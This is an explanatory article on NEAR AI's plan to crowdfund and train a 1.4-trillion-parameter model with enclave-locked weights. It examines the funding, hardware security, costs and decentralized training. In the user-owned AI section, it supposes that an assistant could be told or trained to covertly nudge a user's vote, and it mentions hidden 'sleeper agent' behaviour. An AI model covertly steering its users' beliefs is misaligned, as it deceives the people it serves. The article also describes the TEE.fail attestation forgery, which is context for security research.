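# NEAR AI's plan for a crowdfunded 1.4-trillion-parameter open model

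## The announcement of November 2024 and the reasons given for it

NEAR AI is the artificial intelligence project of Illia Polosukhin and Alex Skidanov, the founders of the NEAR blockchain. On 10 November 2024, at the Redacted conference in Bangkok, NEAR AI announced that it would train an open language model with 1.4 trillion parameters, about three and a half times as many as Meta's largest open model had. Polosukhin published the plan in a launch post, *NEAR AI Launches Research Hub to Build the Next Frontier AI Model*.

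The NEAR blockchain, or NEAR Protocol, is a public ledger on which people make payments and run programs. Its coin is also called NEAR. The NEAR Foundation is a Swiss non-profit that pays for work related to the blockchain, and Polosukhin was its chief executive in 2024. NEAR AI is the project that set out to build the model.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Developers first split a vast body of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right answer a little more likely. A shorter second stage then teaches the model to follow instructions. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training is a huge one-time expense, while inference costs a little at every use. NEAR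 AI's funding plan depends on charging for inference to pay for training.

A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it. This is less than full openness, because the developer may still keep the training data and code private. The chip maker NVIDIA points out that without the data, researchers lose the ability to trace an answer back to the training examples that resemble it.

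Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, was the main point of comparison for open models late that year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion text tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). It is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of them. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the training took more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta believed the result to be the largest and most capable openly available model in the world. A press report quoted by beSpacific described it as the biggest open model in recent years, but not the biggest ever.

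Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, which compares models on a combined benchmark score, ranks Llama 3.1-405B second of the 67 models tracked at its release and 169th of the 248 tracked since. At 1.4 trillion parameters, NEAR AI's proposed model would have been much larger than any model whose weights Meta had released by November 2024. Alibaba has since released the weights of a larger model, Qwen3.8-Max. NVIDIA reports that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion for each text token.

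### How the founders came to the plan

Polosukhin and seven others co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His team at Google worked on answering questions from search results. The best models then read one word at a time and were far too slow to get through a batch of articles. In *User-Owned AI*, a September 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Polosukhin says this was one of the motives for the transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel.

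He left Google in 2017, before any of the other seven, and founded NEAR AI with Skidanov, a fellow software engineer. He told CNBC, in a story that NBC Chicago carried, that Google was a fine place for research but had too many processes for someone who wanted to get a product to users quickly.

The product was to be a machine that could program. *Neural Program Search* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2018) described an early version. A user supplied a short description of a task in ordinary language and a few example inputs with their correct outputs. The system then used a neural network to guide its search for a matching program in a small programming language designed for the purpose.

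Polosukhin later estimated that NEAR AI had a tenth, or perhaps a hundredth, of the computing power it needed for this. It tried to compensate with better training data, and paid computer science students in developing countries a few dollars a day to write bits of code for given instructions, or instructions for given code. Getting the money to them was difficult because students in China had WeChat Pay but no bank accounts, Ukrainian law required people who received dollars to sell half of them, and neither PayPal nor TransferWise reached everyone. The founders looked for a blockchain that could handle many tiny payments across borders. In 2018 they concluded that none was fast or simple enough, and decided to build one themselves before going back to AI. Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that they had expected this to take six months. The NEAR blockchain went live in October 2020,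 and the AI team began to re-form only around 2022 and 2023.

The return became official in May 2024, when Polosukhin (2024), in *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, announced a research laboratory under himself and Skidanov. Its first task, close to the old one, was to create an "AI Developer" that would build whole blockchain applications from a user's description. Six months later, the launch post gave the 1.4-trillion-parameter model as NEAR AI's first goal. Polosukhin did not say in the post what had become of the AI Developer or why the ambition had grown. The new plan did, however, resume the unfinished work of 2017, with many scattered contributors, a blockchain to pay them, and a shortage of computing power to overcome.

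### Seven sizes and a thousand entrants

Frontier laboratories usually test new ideas on small models, keep what works, and test it again at larger sizes before committing to an expensive training run. NEAR AI proposed to run this process as a public contest.

A new competition for models of 0.5 billion parameters would open each month. NEAR AI would supply the computing resources, so entrants would not need their own cluster of chips. They could work on the training loop, to make it faster or produce a better model, or on preparing and filtering the data. The results would be scored on a publicly available benchmark, a standard test. The best performers would go on to build the best possible model of 2 billion parameters, and the best of those would move up through 8, 30, 70 and 350 billion to 1.4 trillion, using the findings from the lower levels at each stage. Newcomers could enter at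 the bottom in any monthly round.

The model grows 2,800-fold from the first size to the last, mostly by a factor of about four at each step. Polosukhin suggested that the number of participants might fall from a thousand at the start to about 20 at the end, which would mean roughly half the group dropping out at each of the six promotions if the cuts were even. He expected the work to change because a thousand people with small models can sensibly compete, but 20 people with one enormous model have to cooperate. He also expected each successive, smaller group to have more resources.

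The first contest was open for applications when the post appeared. The post did not specify which benchmark would decide, how much computing power each entrant would get, how long each level would last, or when the final model would be ready. It described two problems beyond the research itself. The model would have to be trainable on machines in different places with slow connections between them, and it would have to earn money once it was built.

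### Who was to pay

Polosukhin told Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, that the model would cost about $160 million and that NEAR AI would raise the money by selling crypto tokens. Each model would have its own token, separate from the NEAR coin, and sales of that token would finance the model's training. People would pay to use the finished model, and the income would go to the token's holders and also be reinvested in the next model. Unless the holders themselves chose to reinvest, paying them would leave less money for the next model.

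Polosukhin described the funding differently in the launch post. He put the cost of training a model with more than a trillion parameters at "hundreds of millions of dollars", which usually implies more than $160 million. He wrote that the open-source community could "continuously pool resources" through payment channels, which let people make many small payments and settle them on a blockchain later. He did not mention a token sale. He also promised that contributors could be certain their investment would pay off. No payment system can guarantee that, because even if a technical lock forces users to pay, too few people may want to use the model.

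By September 2025 Polosukhin was describing the token mainly as a way to pay contributors. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would issue a token for the 1.4-trillion-parameter model and distribute it in return for computing power, data and research, and that token holders would receive the revenue from the model's use. When the host, Nathan Labenz, brought up the $160 million, Polosukhin replied that the cost had been falling since he first gave that figure. The token could be both sold to fund the model and given to contributors, but the risks differ. A buyer risks cash on a model that does not yet exist, while a researcher or chip owner risks going unpaid for work, or for machine time that someone else would have rented.

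### The case for user-owned AI

The launch post begins with the sentence "Open Source is broken." It first argues that if models keep growing as they have, each generation will cost several times as much to train as the one before, and only a few very rich companies will be able to afford it. Everybody else will then be able to run, study or build on only what those companies decide to give away. Polosukhin named Meta as one of the few that gave anything away.

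Meta's conduct since then is fair evidence for him. When it released Llama 3.1, Meta argued that open models would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small few", which is very close to Polosukhin's position. It later turned to closed models. In October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model of 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion at a time (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated this as a change of direction. The change was partial, because Meta meant to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta thus decided that the public would get a large open model but not its best one. Still, Alibaba,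 a company in another country, has released a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and a public that can turn to several such companies is less exposed than one that relies on Meta alone.

Goodwill matters so much to open developers because they have no obvious income. A company with a closed model sells access to it and spends the revenue on a bigger one. Labenz cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the company as a whole may lose money while each model, considered separately, earns back several times its training cost. Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that he had exactly this pattern in mind for NEAR AI. The developer of an open model cannot easily follow it, since anyone can download the weights and run them without paying, or sell access to them in competition with those who paid to train the model. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its data and code along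 with its weights, relies on outside support, including a partnership between NVIDIA and the US National Science Foundation that the NSF presents as a way to keep American open models in the lead. Polosukhin's solution was a model that anyone could copy but would have to pay to use, because it would run only inside protected areas of certain chips.

The remaining argument is about influence, and Polosukhin has made it the longest. In 2023 he told CoinDesk that he did not want AI to be "controlled and biased by a single company". He expects people to increasingly deal with the world through an AI assistant that knows their whole situation, reads the news for them and acts on their behalf. Whoever can alter that assistant slightly can alter what its user believes. As an example, he suggests telling ChatGPT to subtly persuade you to vote for a candidate you dislike, then talking to it about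 something else. By his account, it will begin to shift the emphasis of its answers. A company could put the same instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, or train the model to behave this way, and the user would have no way of knowing. The argument depends only on outsiders being unable to check, which is true of a closed model that they reach over the internet, so it applies even if no company is doing this today.

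Polosukhin calls the alternative "user-owned AI". He described it to CNBC, in the NBC Chicago story, as AI "that optimizes for the privacy and sovereignty of users". According to the summary of TWIML AI's podcast episode *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin*, training should be open, so that others can look for hidden biases and for "sleeper agents", meaning harmful behaviour that stays dormant until triggered. Users should be able to verify that they are getting the model they were promised, and there should be formal guarantees about what an AI agent can do when it acts for someone. Open weights alone would not meet these demands, because a published model can still have been trained on secret data, and a company that hosts it can still secretly add its own instructions.

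Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that all this called for "a movement, not a company", since another company with the same aim would end up where the others had. He planned to hold the movement together with the contest and the model token. They also give the word "owned" a second sense, because token holders, who need not use the model, would receive a share of its revenue. A user without tokens would pay for each answer, much as a closed laboratory's customers do, and would get privacy and the ability to check the model, but no share of the revenue.

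## How the model was to be open and still paid for

NEAR AI planned to charge for a model that anyone could copy by publishing its weights in a form that would work only inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a chip whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. In the launch post, Polosukhin gave the example of Alice running a program on Bob's computer. Alice can be certain that Bob is running exactly that program and that he cannot spy on it. If the program includes both the model and a check for payment, Bob has to pay to use the model even though he owns the machine and has a copy of the weights.

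NEAR AI developed the idea in a preprint, *Decentralized Confidential Machine Learning*, which Polosukhin presented at NVIDIA's GTC conference on 19 March 2025 (NEAR, 2025). It remains a design, which NEAR AI calls "a technical vision" in its current research description. The models NEAR AI serves from enclaves today are open-weight models from other developers.

### From encrypted weights to a shared fee

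The weights would have to be secret from the start, so NEAR AI meant to train the model on machines with enclaves. Otherwise, whoever ran the machines could keep a readable copy. NEAR AI would then publish the weights in encrypted form. Anyone could download and share the file, but it would be useless without the decryption key.

A machine would get the key only after attestation. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes an attestation as a cryptographically signed proof that an enclave is running the expected code. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains how this works on the company's GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Each GPU leaves the factory with a private signing key that no software can read. When a server starts up, the GPU signs a report on its hardware, and the main processor, made by Intel or AMD, supplies its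 own report. A verification service compares both reports with a list of known good configurations. If they match, the server can receive its secrets, including the key to a model. Whoever decides which programs count as good therefore controls who can run the model.

According to *Decentralized Confidential Machine Learning*, NEAR AI's summary of the preprint, a user would attach proof of payment to every request and receive proof of the computation. NEAR AI's cloud service already provides the privacy component. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and a program in an enclave decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The user can also request a signed report to check.

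Polosukhin told The Cognitive Revolution that the user's fee would go partly to the owner of the hardware and partly to the model's developer, or to the token holders if the model had its own token. People who supplied data could also earn a share whenever a model used it, much as musicians do on Spotify.

The fees would go through payment channels. *Airtnt* (2018) had already proposed combining these with enclaves. In its system, a customer pays for an enclave's work in small instalments and receives the next part of the result after each one, so that neither side can defraud the other.

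A customer who has paid also needs some assurance that an answer will come. *Proof of Response* (Polosukhin and Skidanov, 2025) proposed a network in which a request passes along a chain of computers, each linked to the next by a payment channel and a promised maximum delay. If the last computer doesn't respond, the one before it must either cut the link and prove that it did, or pay for the extra waiting time. Each computer passes the proof or the money back towards the customer. By repeating the request, the customer will eventually either get a signed answer or isolate the unresponsive computer from the network, in which case a program on the blockchain can take that computer's deposit. The protocol establishes only whether an answer came, so attestation is still needed to establish whether the right model produced it.

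### Why enclaves, and what they cost in speed

Cryptographers have two other ways to run a model on a stranger's machine, and neither requires trusting a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets a computer prove that it did a calculation correctly, without anyone repeating the work. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted.

NEAR AI rejected zero-knowledge proofs partly because the computer that produces the proof still sees the user's data. It also considered both zero-knowledge proofs and homomorphic encryption too slow. In September 2025 Polosukhin put the slowdown at about a thousandfold for the fastest zero-knowledge systems and between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold for homomorphic encryption. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) likewise rules out zero-knowledge proofs for models with billions of parameters, because the computation needed for proving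 grows faster than the calculation itself. Polosukhin put the slowdown for enclaves at 1 to 5%. He called them a "pragmatic middle ground", since users would still have to trust the hardware companies.

The preprint included NEAR AI's own comparison of popular models inside and outside enclaves. Other tests of the same technology support Polosukhin's range for many uses. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and Zhou, 2024) found a performance loss below 5% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models and long texts. Zhu, Yin and Zhou work at Phala, NEAR AI's partner on enclave software. They found that the GPU computes at nearly full speed and that most of the delay comes from moving data between it and the main processor. A large model does more computing for each transfer, so it loses proportionally less. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports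 under 1% added delay for a 32-billion-parameter model reading about 8,000 text tokens.

Busy servers and mixture-of-experts models can lose much more. On its newer B300 chips, NVIDIA measured losses of 1 to 7.5% for a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, using software adjusted for enclaves. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports losses of 1.1% for a lightly loaded service, 13 to 14% for two dense models, and 25 to 28% for mixture-of-experts models, which cause more traffic between processor and GPU. Phala recovered more than half of the loss on one dense model by changing only how the software scheduled its transfers. Even a 28% loss is far less than a thousandfold slowdown, so NEAR AI had good reason to choose enclaves, but an operator could not count on losing only 1 to 5%.

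Training is a harder case. The title of a post by Chugh in *GPU Confidential Computing* gives the overhead of enclaves as "7% or 41x", and the severe slowdowns occur when training is spread over several GPUs. To avoid them by training outside enclaves and encrypting the weights afterwards, NEAR AI would have to trust everyone who supplied a machine.

### Open recipe, locked weights

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI systems in October 2024, two weeks before the launch post. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. The developer must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

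Polosukhin promised more on data than the definition requires. All the raw data and the programs that processed it would be public, and anyone could verify how NEAR AI had trained the model. Sharing the file would also be free.

The plan does not provide the freedom to use the model, because a user would need an approved chip and would have to pay for every request. It provides the freedoms to study and change the model only in part. NEAR AI said that people could fine-tune it (train it a little further) on their own data inside an enclave and sell the use of the result. But they could not search the weights for hidden behaviour, or shrink the model to fit an ordinary computer, unless an approved program let them. NEAR AI also lists as an advantage that creators could add safety restrictions. Such restrictions might be wise, and would be harder to remove than those of an open-weight model,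 but a user who cannot remove them is not free to use the model for any purpose.

Meta released Llama's weights and kept its training data private. NEAR AI proposed almost exactly the reverse, with public training data and locked weights. It answers purists by saying that "most open source AI is really just open weights" and that the developers of open models have no sustainable business. Both points are fair, but a model with locked weights is not open source. Publishing the training recipe would still help anyone looking for bias in the data, and it would limit prices somewhat, because a rival with enough money could train the same model and give it away.

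Polosukhin's vocabulary later changed. In September 2025, he told The Cognitive Revolution that the developer of an open-source model would upload it to NEAR AI's system, while the developer of a closed-source model would "encrypt and upload it". By that usage, the encrypted model described in the launch post is closed-source. He also spoke of training on users' private data, with only the filtering program open to inspection. That would give contributors more privacy, but outsiders could no longer examine everything used to train the model.

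### Whether the model would fit

In the same interview, Polosukhin acknowledged that confidential mode worked only within a single machine, which meant eight GPUs. He said that practically every open model of the time fit within that limit. The 1.4-trillion-parameter model he had announced in 2024 would have been too large. At 8 bits per parameter, a common setting for inference, its parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, while eight H100s, the chips named in the launch post, have 0.64 terabytes of memory in total. Even at 4 bits per parameter, which risks lowering quality, they would take up 0.7 terabytes.

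Newer chips have removed this obstacle. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, according to the cloud provider Spheron, so eight hold 1.13 terabytes, enough for the 4-bit version. Eight B300s hold more than 2 terabytes, which leaves room for the 8-bit version and its working memory, and NVIDIA supports enclaves that span all eight. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the later Vera Rubin platform as suitable for enclaves. A much larger successor could still exceed the eight-GPU limit. Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model, for instance, would need 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits.

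The launch post promised that people could run the model locally if they had a machine with an enclave. In practice, they would need a server with eight NVIDIA data-centre chips, so nearly everyone would have to send requests to someone else's machine.

### Whether the lock would hold

Polosukhin argued in September 2025 that breaking an enclave would be extremely expensive, because the attacker would have to tamper with nanometre-scale circuits, and might yield only a stranger's question about "which cat to pick". Researchers soon published a much cheaper method that doesn't require tampering with the chip.

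In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the connection between the processor and its memory. Intel's server processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers built a probe for under $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and fitted it between processor and memory. They recorded the encrypted traffic while the processor signed an attestation, matched the repeated patterns against a table, and worked out the secret signing key. With that key they could sign a false attestation for any machine. They also reused an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and passed every check while running programs with no enclave protection. One of their targets was dstack, Phala's enclave software.

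Researchers disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025, a month after a related one called WireTap. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the crypto project Ritual, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes once the attacker has access to the machine. NEAR AI had called side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a chip's outward behaviour, "an addressable problem", but Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the encryption on its existing processors, so an update cannot fix this attack. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop.

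That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre where the customer trusts the owner. NEAR AI's network was supposed to admit anyone with suitable hardware, including people who would profit from breaking it. A hardware owner with a forged attestation could obtain the model's decryption key outside any enclave. Stealing a model that cost $160 million to train would justify far more effort than stealing a user's question. NEAR AI could not repair the damage afterwards, because once one person published the readable weights, everyone could run the model for free. There is a precedent for such a theft in Unmitigated Risk's timeline, which includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory.

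The Ritual engineer notes that having several operators run the same calculation makes the result more trustworthy, since one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer, but that giving several operators the same secret makes it less safe, since any dishonest one can leak it. NEAR AI's lock depends on a secret. After TEE.fail, some crypto projects began to accept only machines they could verify were in secure premises. The same rule would protect NEAR AI's weights much better, but it would exclude the independent owners and home users to whom NEAR AI had promised access.

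Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that runs inside the enclave. On 8 November 2026 an intruder exploited one in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to run models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder gained control of code on one server and could have observed the requests in progress there, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents running outside enclaves. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the exposed credentials.

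The breach involved user requests, not encrypted weights, so it did not test the payment lock. However, the lock would share the weakness the breach revealed. Attestation confirms which program is running, but the approved program may have a flaw, and a locked model's weights must be readable in the enclave's memory while the model answers.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long and Hewa Koneputugodage, 2026) describes another way, besides enclaves, to stop contributors from taking a model. The system splits the model among the people who train and run it, so that nobody ever holds all the weights. It also keeps altering the pieces in ways that cancel out when they work together, which makes pieces copied at different times incompatible. This suits a network that charges for answers but not NEAR AI's original promise, because there would be no complete model for anyone to copy and run at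 home.

### Whether the buyers could get their money back

Even with a perfect lock, repayment would depend on how much people used the model and at what price. Suppose, as an illustration and not a NEAR AI forecast, that holders of the model token receive $0.50 per million text tokens after the hardware owners take their share. Repaying $160 million would then take 320 trillion text tokens, about 20 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. At 160 trillion a year, the holders would break even in two years.

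This assumes a steady price, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the holders' share fell at the same rate in yearly steps, 160 trillion text tokens a year would bring in $80 million in the first year, about $6 million in the second and half a million in the third. The total would stay below $87 million however long people used the model.

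Several things could improve on this. Use might grow as the price fell, some customers might pay extra for privacy, and training costs have been falling. But prices have fallen partly because smaller models have been catching up with larger ones, which doesn't make a 1.4-trillion-parameter model cheaper to run. Anyone hosting a comparable open-weight model could also charge for the computing alone, because they would have no token holders to repay. The buyers' best chance would be a model that was clearly better than the free ones for its first year or so.

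This kind of token would also probably count as a security under US law. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that people buy a security when they invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Buyers of the model token would fund a single training project and expect a share of revenue from a model that NEAR AI and its researchers had built. Contributors who received tokens for work or machine time might argue that they had invested no money, but courts have sometimes accepted goods and services as an investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission has softened its approach since 2025 and regards most crypto tokens as outside securities law, but it still applies the Howey test when an issuer sells a token by promising profits from the issuer's own future work. NEAR AI would therefore probably have to register a US sale or find an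 exemption. Many exemptions limit who may buy or how much the seller may raise, which is awkward for a plan to raise $160 million from the public.

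## Whether such a model could be trained

Skidanov himself raised the main technical doubt when NEAR AI announced the plan. He said the training run would need either tens of thousands of GPUs in one place or a technology for training over slow networks. That technology did not yet exist, he said, although research at Google DeepMind suggested that it was possible.

Few outsiders seem to have criticised this plan in print, but many researchers doubt the general approach of training a model across scattered machines. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz recalls a debate in San Francisco at which a leading researcher said it was "like fighting gravity". Cruz, who builds systems for this kind of training at the company Macrocosmos, accepts that most of the field agrees.

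### What the computing would cost

Training takes about six operations per parameter per text token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust it. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), the figure Meta reported.

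For a dense model of 1.4 trillion parameters and 15 trillion text tokens, about as many as Meta used, the sum is:

6 × (1.4 × 10¹²) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take about 88 million H100-hours, which would cost about $175 million at $2 an hour and take six months on 20,000 H100s. Polosukhin's $160 million and Skidanov's tens of thousands of GPUs were therefore both reasonable figures for a dense model.

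The cost estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs, staff, data and any slowdown from enclaves. Failures are routine at this scale. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3.1 run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Fifteen trillion text tokens is also low for a model this large. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study led to a rule of thumb of about 20 text tokens per parameter. For this model, that would be 28 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $330 million.

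The launch post did not specify a dense model, and a mixture-of-experts model would be far cheaper to train because it uses only some of its parameters to process each text token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 40 times less than the dense model would need. A 1.4-trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would use about 45 billion parameters at a time and need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost less than $6 million at the same price and efficiency. Mixture-of-experts training is often less efficient because the chips spend more time passing data around, but even at half the efficiency the cost would stay below $12 million. However, a dense model of the same size, trained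 on the same text, would normally be better.

A small open project has since completed a run of nearly this size. Marin, which began at Stanford University, finished the main training of a mixture-of-experts model on 5 November 2026 (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026). The model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion at a time and was trained on 18 trillion text tokens. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, puts the computing at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 GPUs each. Marin had ten full-time staff (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026) and publishes its code, data recipe and training logs as it works. It sold no crypto tokens, but it relied on computing donated by a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model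 training run launched*, 2026).

Better methods have lowered the cost further. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's training recipe matched Kimi K2 with 31 to 58 times less computing, depending on the kind of text. The comparison measured how well each base model, not yet trained to follow instructions, predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. A later run costing about $4 million beat every openly available base model on such tests. These methods would have made NEAR AI's model much cheaper to train, but helped its free rivals just as much.

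### Training over slow connections

Skidanov's other concern was the network. In ordinary training, each group of GPUs processes part of the text, and all the groups exchange and average their adjustments to the model after every step. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange for a 1.4-trillion-parameter model is 2.8 terabytes, which takes more than six hours at 1 gigabit a second. Marin processed 46 million text tokens in each step. With steps of that size, 15 trillion text tokens would require about 325,000 exchanges, and the exchanges alone would take more than 230 years.

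DiLoCo, a method DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes exchanges between sites rare. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone on its own share of the text for perhaps 100 steps, then calculates how far its parameters have moved from their starting values. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start the next round from there. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times the computing of a single data centre for the same result.

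SparseLoCo, a later method, also makes each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, or about 146-fold. Each site saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next round, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. With this compression, one site's update to a 1.4-trillion-parameter model would be about 38 gigabytes. Sending it would take about five minutes at 1 gigabit a second, though the site would also have to download every other site's updates.

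A mixture-of-experts design makes the network problem worse. It would cut the computation per token about thirtyfold, but the sites would still have to exchange updates to all 1.4 trillion parameters. They would finish computing sooner and spend more time waiting for the exchange, unless they exchanged updates less often or divided the experts among themselves.

### What decentralized runs have achieved

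INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, was still in training when NEAR AI announced its plan. Prime Intellect had approved the training sites in advance, and they spent about eight minutes exchanging updates after every 38 minutes of computing. The table compares INTELLECT-1 with later runs and with NEAR AI's target. The FLOP figures follow from the six-operations rule.

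| Model | Parameters | Text tokens | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites with 8 GPUs each |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |
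| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single GPUs in five US data centres |
| NEAR AI's target, dense | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion (assumed) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | |
| NEAR AI's target, mixture-of-experts | 1.4 trillion, 45 billion in use | 15 trillion (assumed) | 4 × 10²⁴ | |

Covenant-72B is the best evidence for Skidanov's hope. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and a program on the Bittensor blockchain rewarded contributors according to how much their updates improved the model. Exchanging updates took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary data centre. Covenant-72B scored lower on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 was almost three years old by then, and *ImportAI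 449* (2026) said that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Consilience 40B did much worse. Nous Research planned to train it on about 20 trillion text tokens, according to Galaxy Research, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous Research then moved on to several other models, as it announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche*.

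In practice, few people could join the Covenant-72B run, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips to have enough memory. Cruz estimates that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameters themselves and the records used to adjust them, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs a little over a terabyte, which eight B200s can hold. A 1.4-trillion-parameter model would need about 22 terabytes, or some 15 eight-chip machines at every site, at around $750 an hour per site. Each copy of the model would also far exceed the eight-GPU limit on enclaves.

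Splitting the model among participants avoids the memory problem. In Pluralis-8B, each contributor's machine held one of seven consecutive sections of the model and passed its results to a machine holding the next. Avraham and colleagues compressed the data passing between sections about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a data centre. The network was 63% as efficient as one built on H100s.

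Orion-100B used the same approach for a much larger model and ran at about 65% of data-centre speed. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, so it tested the training system but not the quality of the resulting model. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 15 trillion tokens would take more than 50 years. More machines would shorten this, but somebody would have to supply them.

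Epoch AI considers the supply of computing a bigger obstacle than the connections between machines. It found that the computing used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind, but was still about a thousandth of what the leading models used. To gauge how much volunteers could supply, it looked at Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on donated computers. At its peak, that network could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, five times what the mixture-of-experts version of NEAR AI's model would need but about a sixth of what the dense version would. Bitcoin suggests that paid contributors could supply much more, because the prospect of payment has drawn in about $30 billion of equipment. Epoch AI concluded that very large decentralized runs were technically feasible but unlikely to match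 those of the leading models this decade.

If the computing used for training grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would reach the mixture-of-experts target around the end of 2026 and the dense target around the start of 2028. However, the later runs in the table used less computing than Covenant-72B, so the trend may already have slowed.

NEAR AI could have avoided most of these difficulties by choosing a mixture-of-experts model and renting one data centre. At 40% efficiency, about 1,300 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands Skidanov expected, could have done the computing in three months. This would have made the model feasible with ordinary methods, but NEAR AI would have had to give up decentralized training.

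### From small contests to a large model

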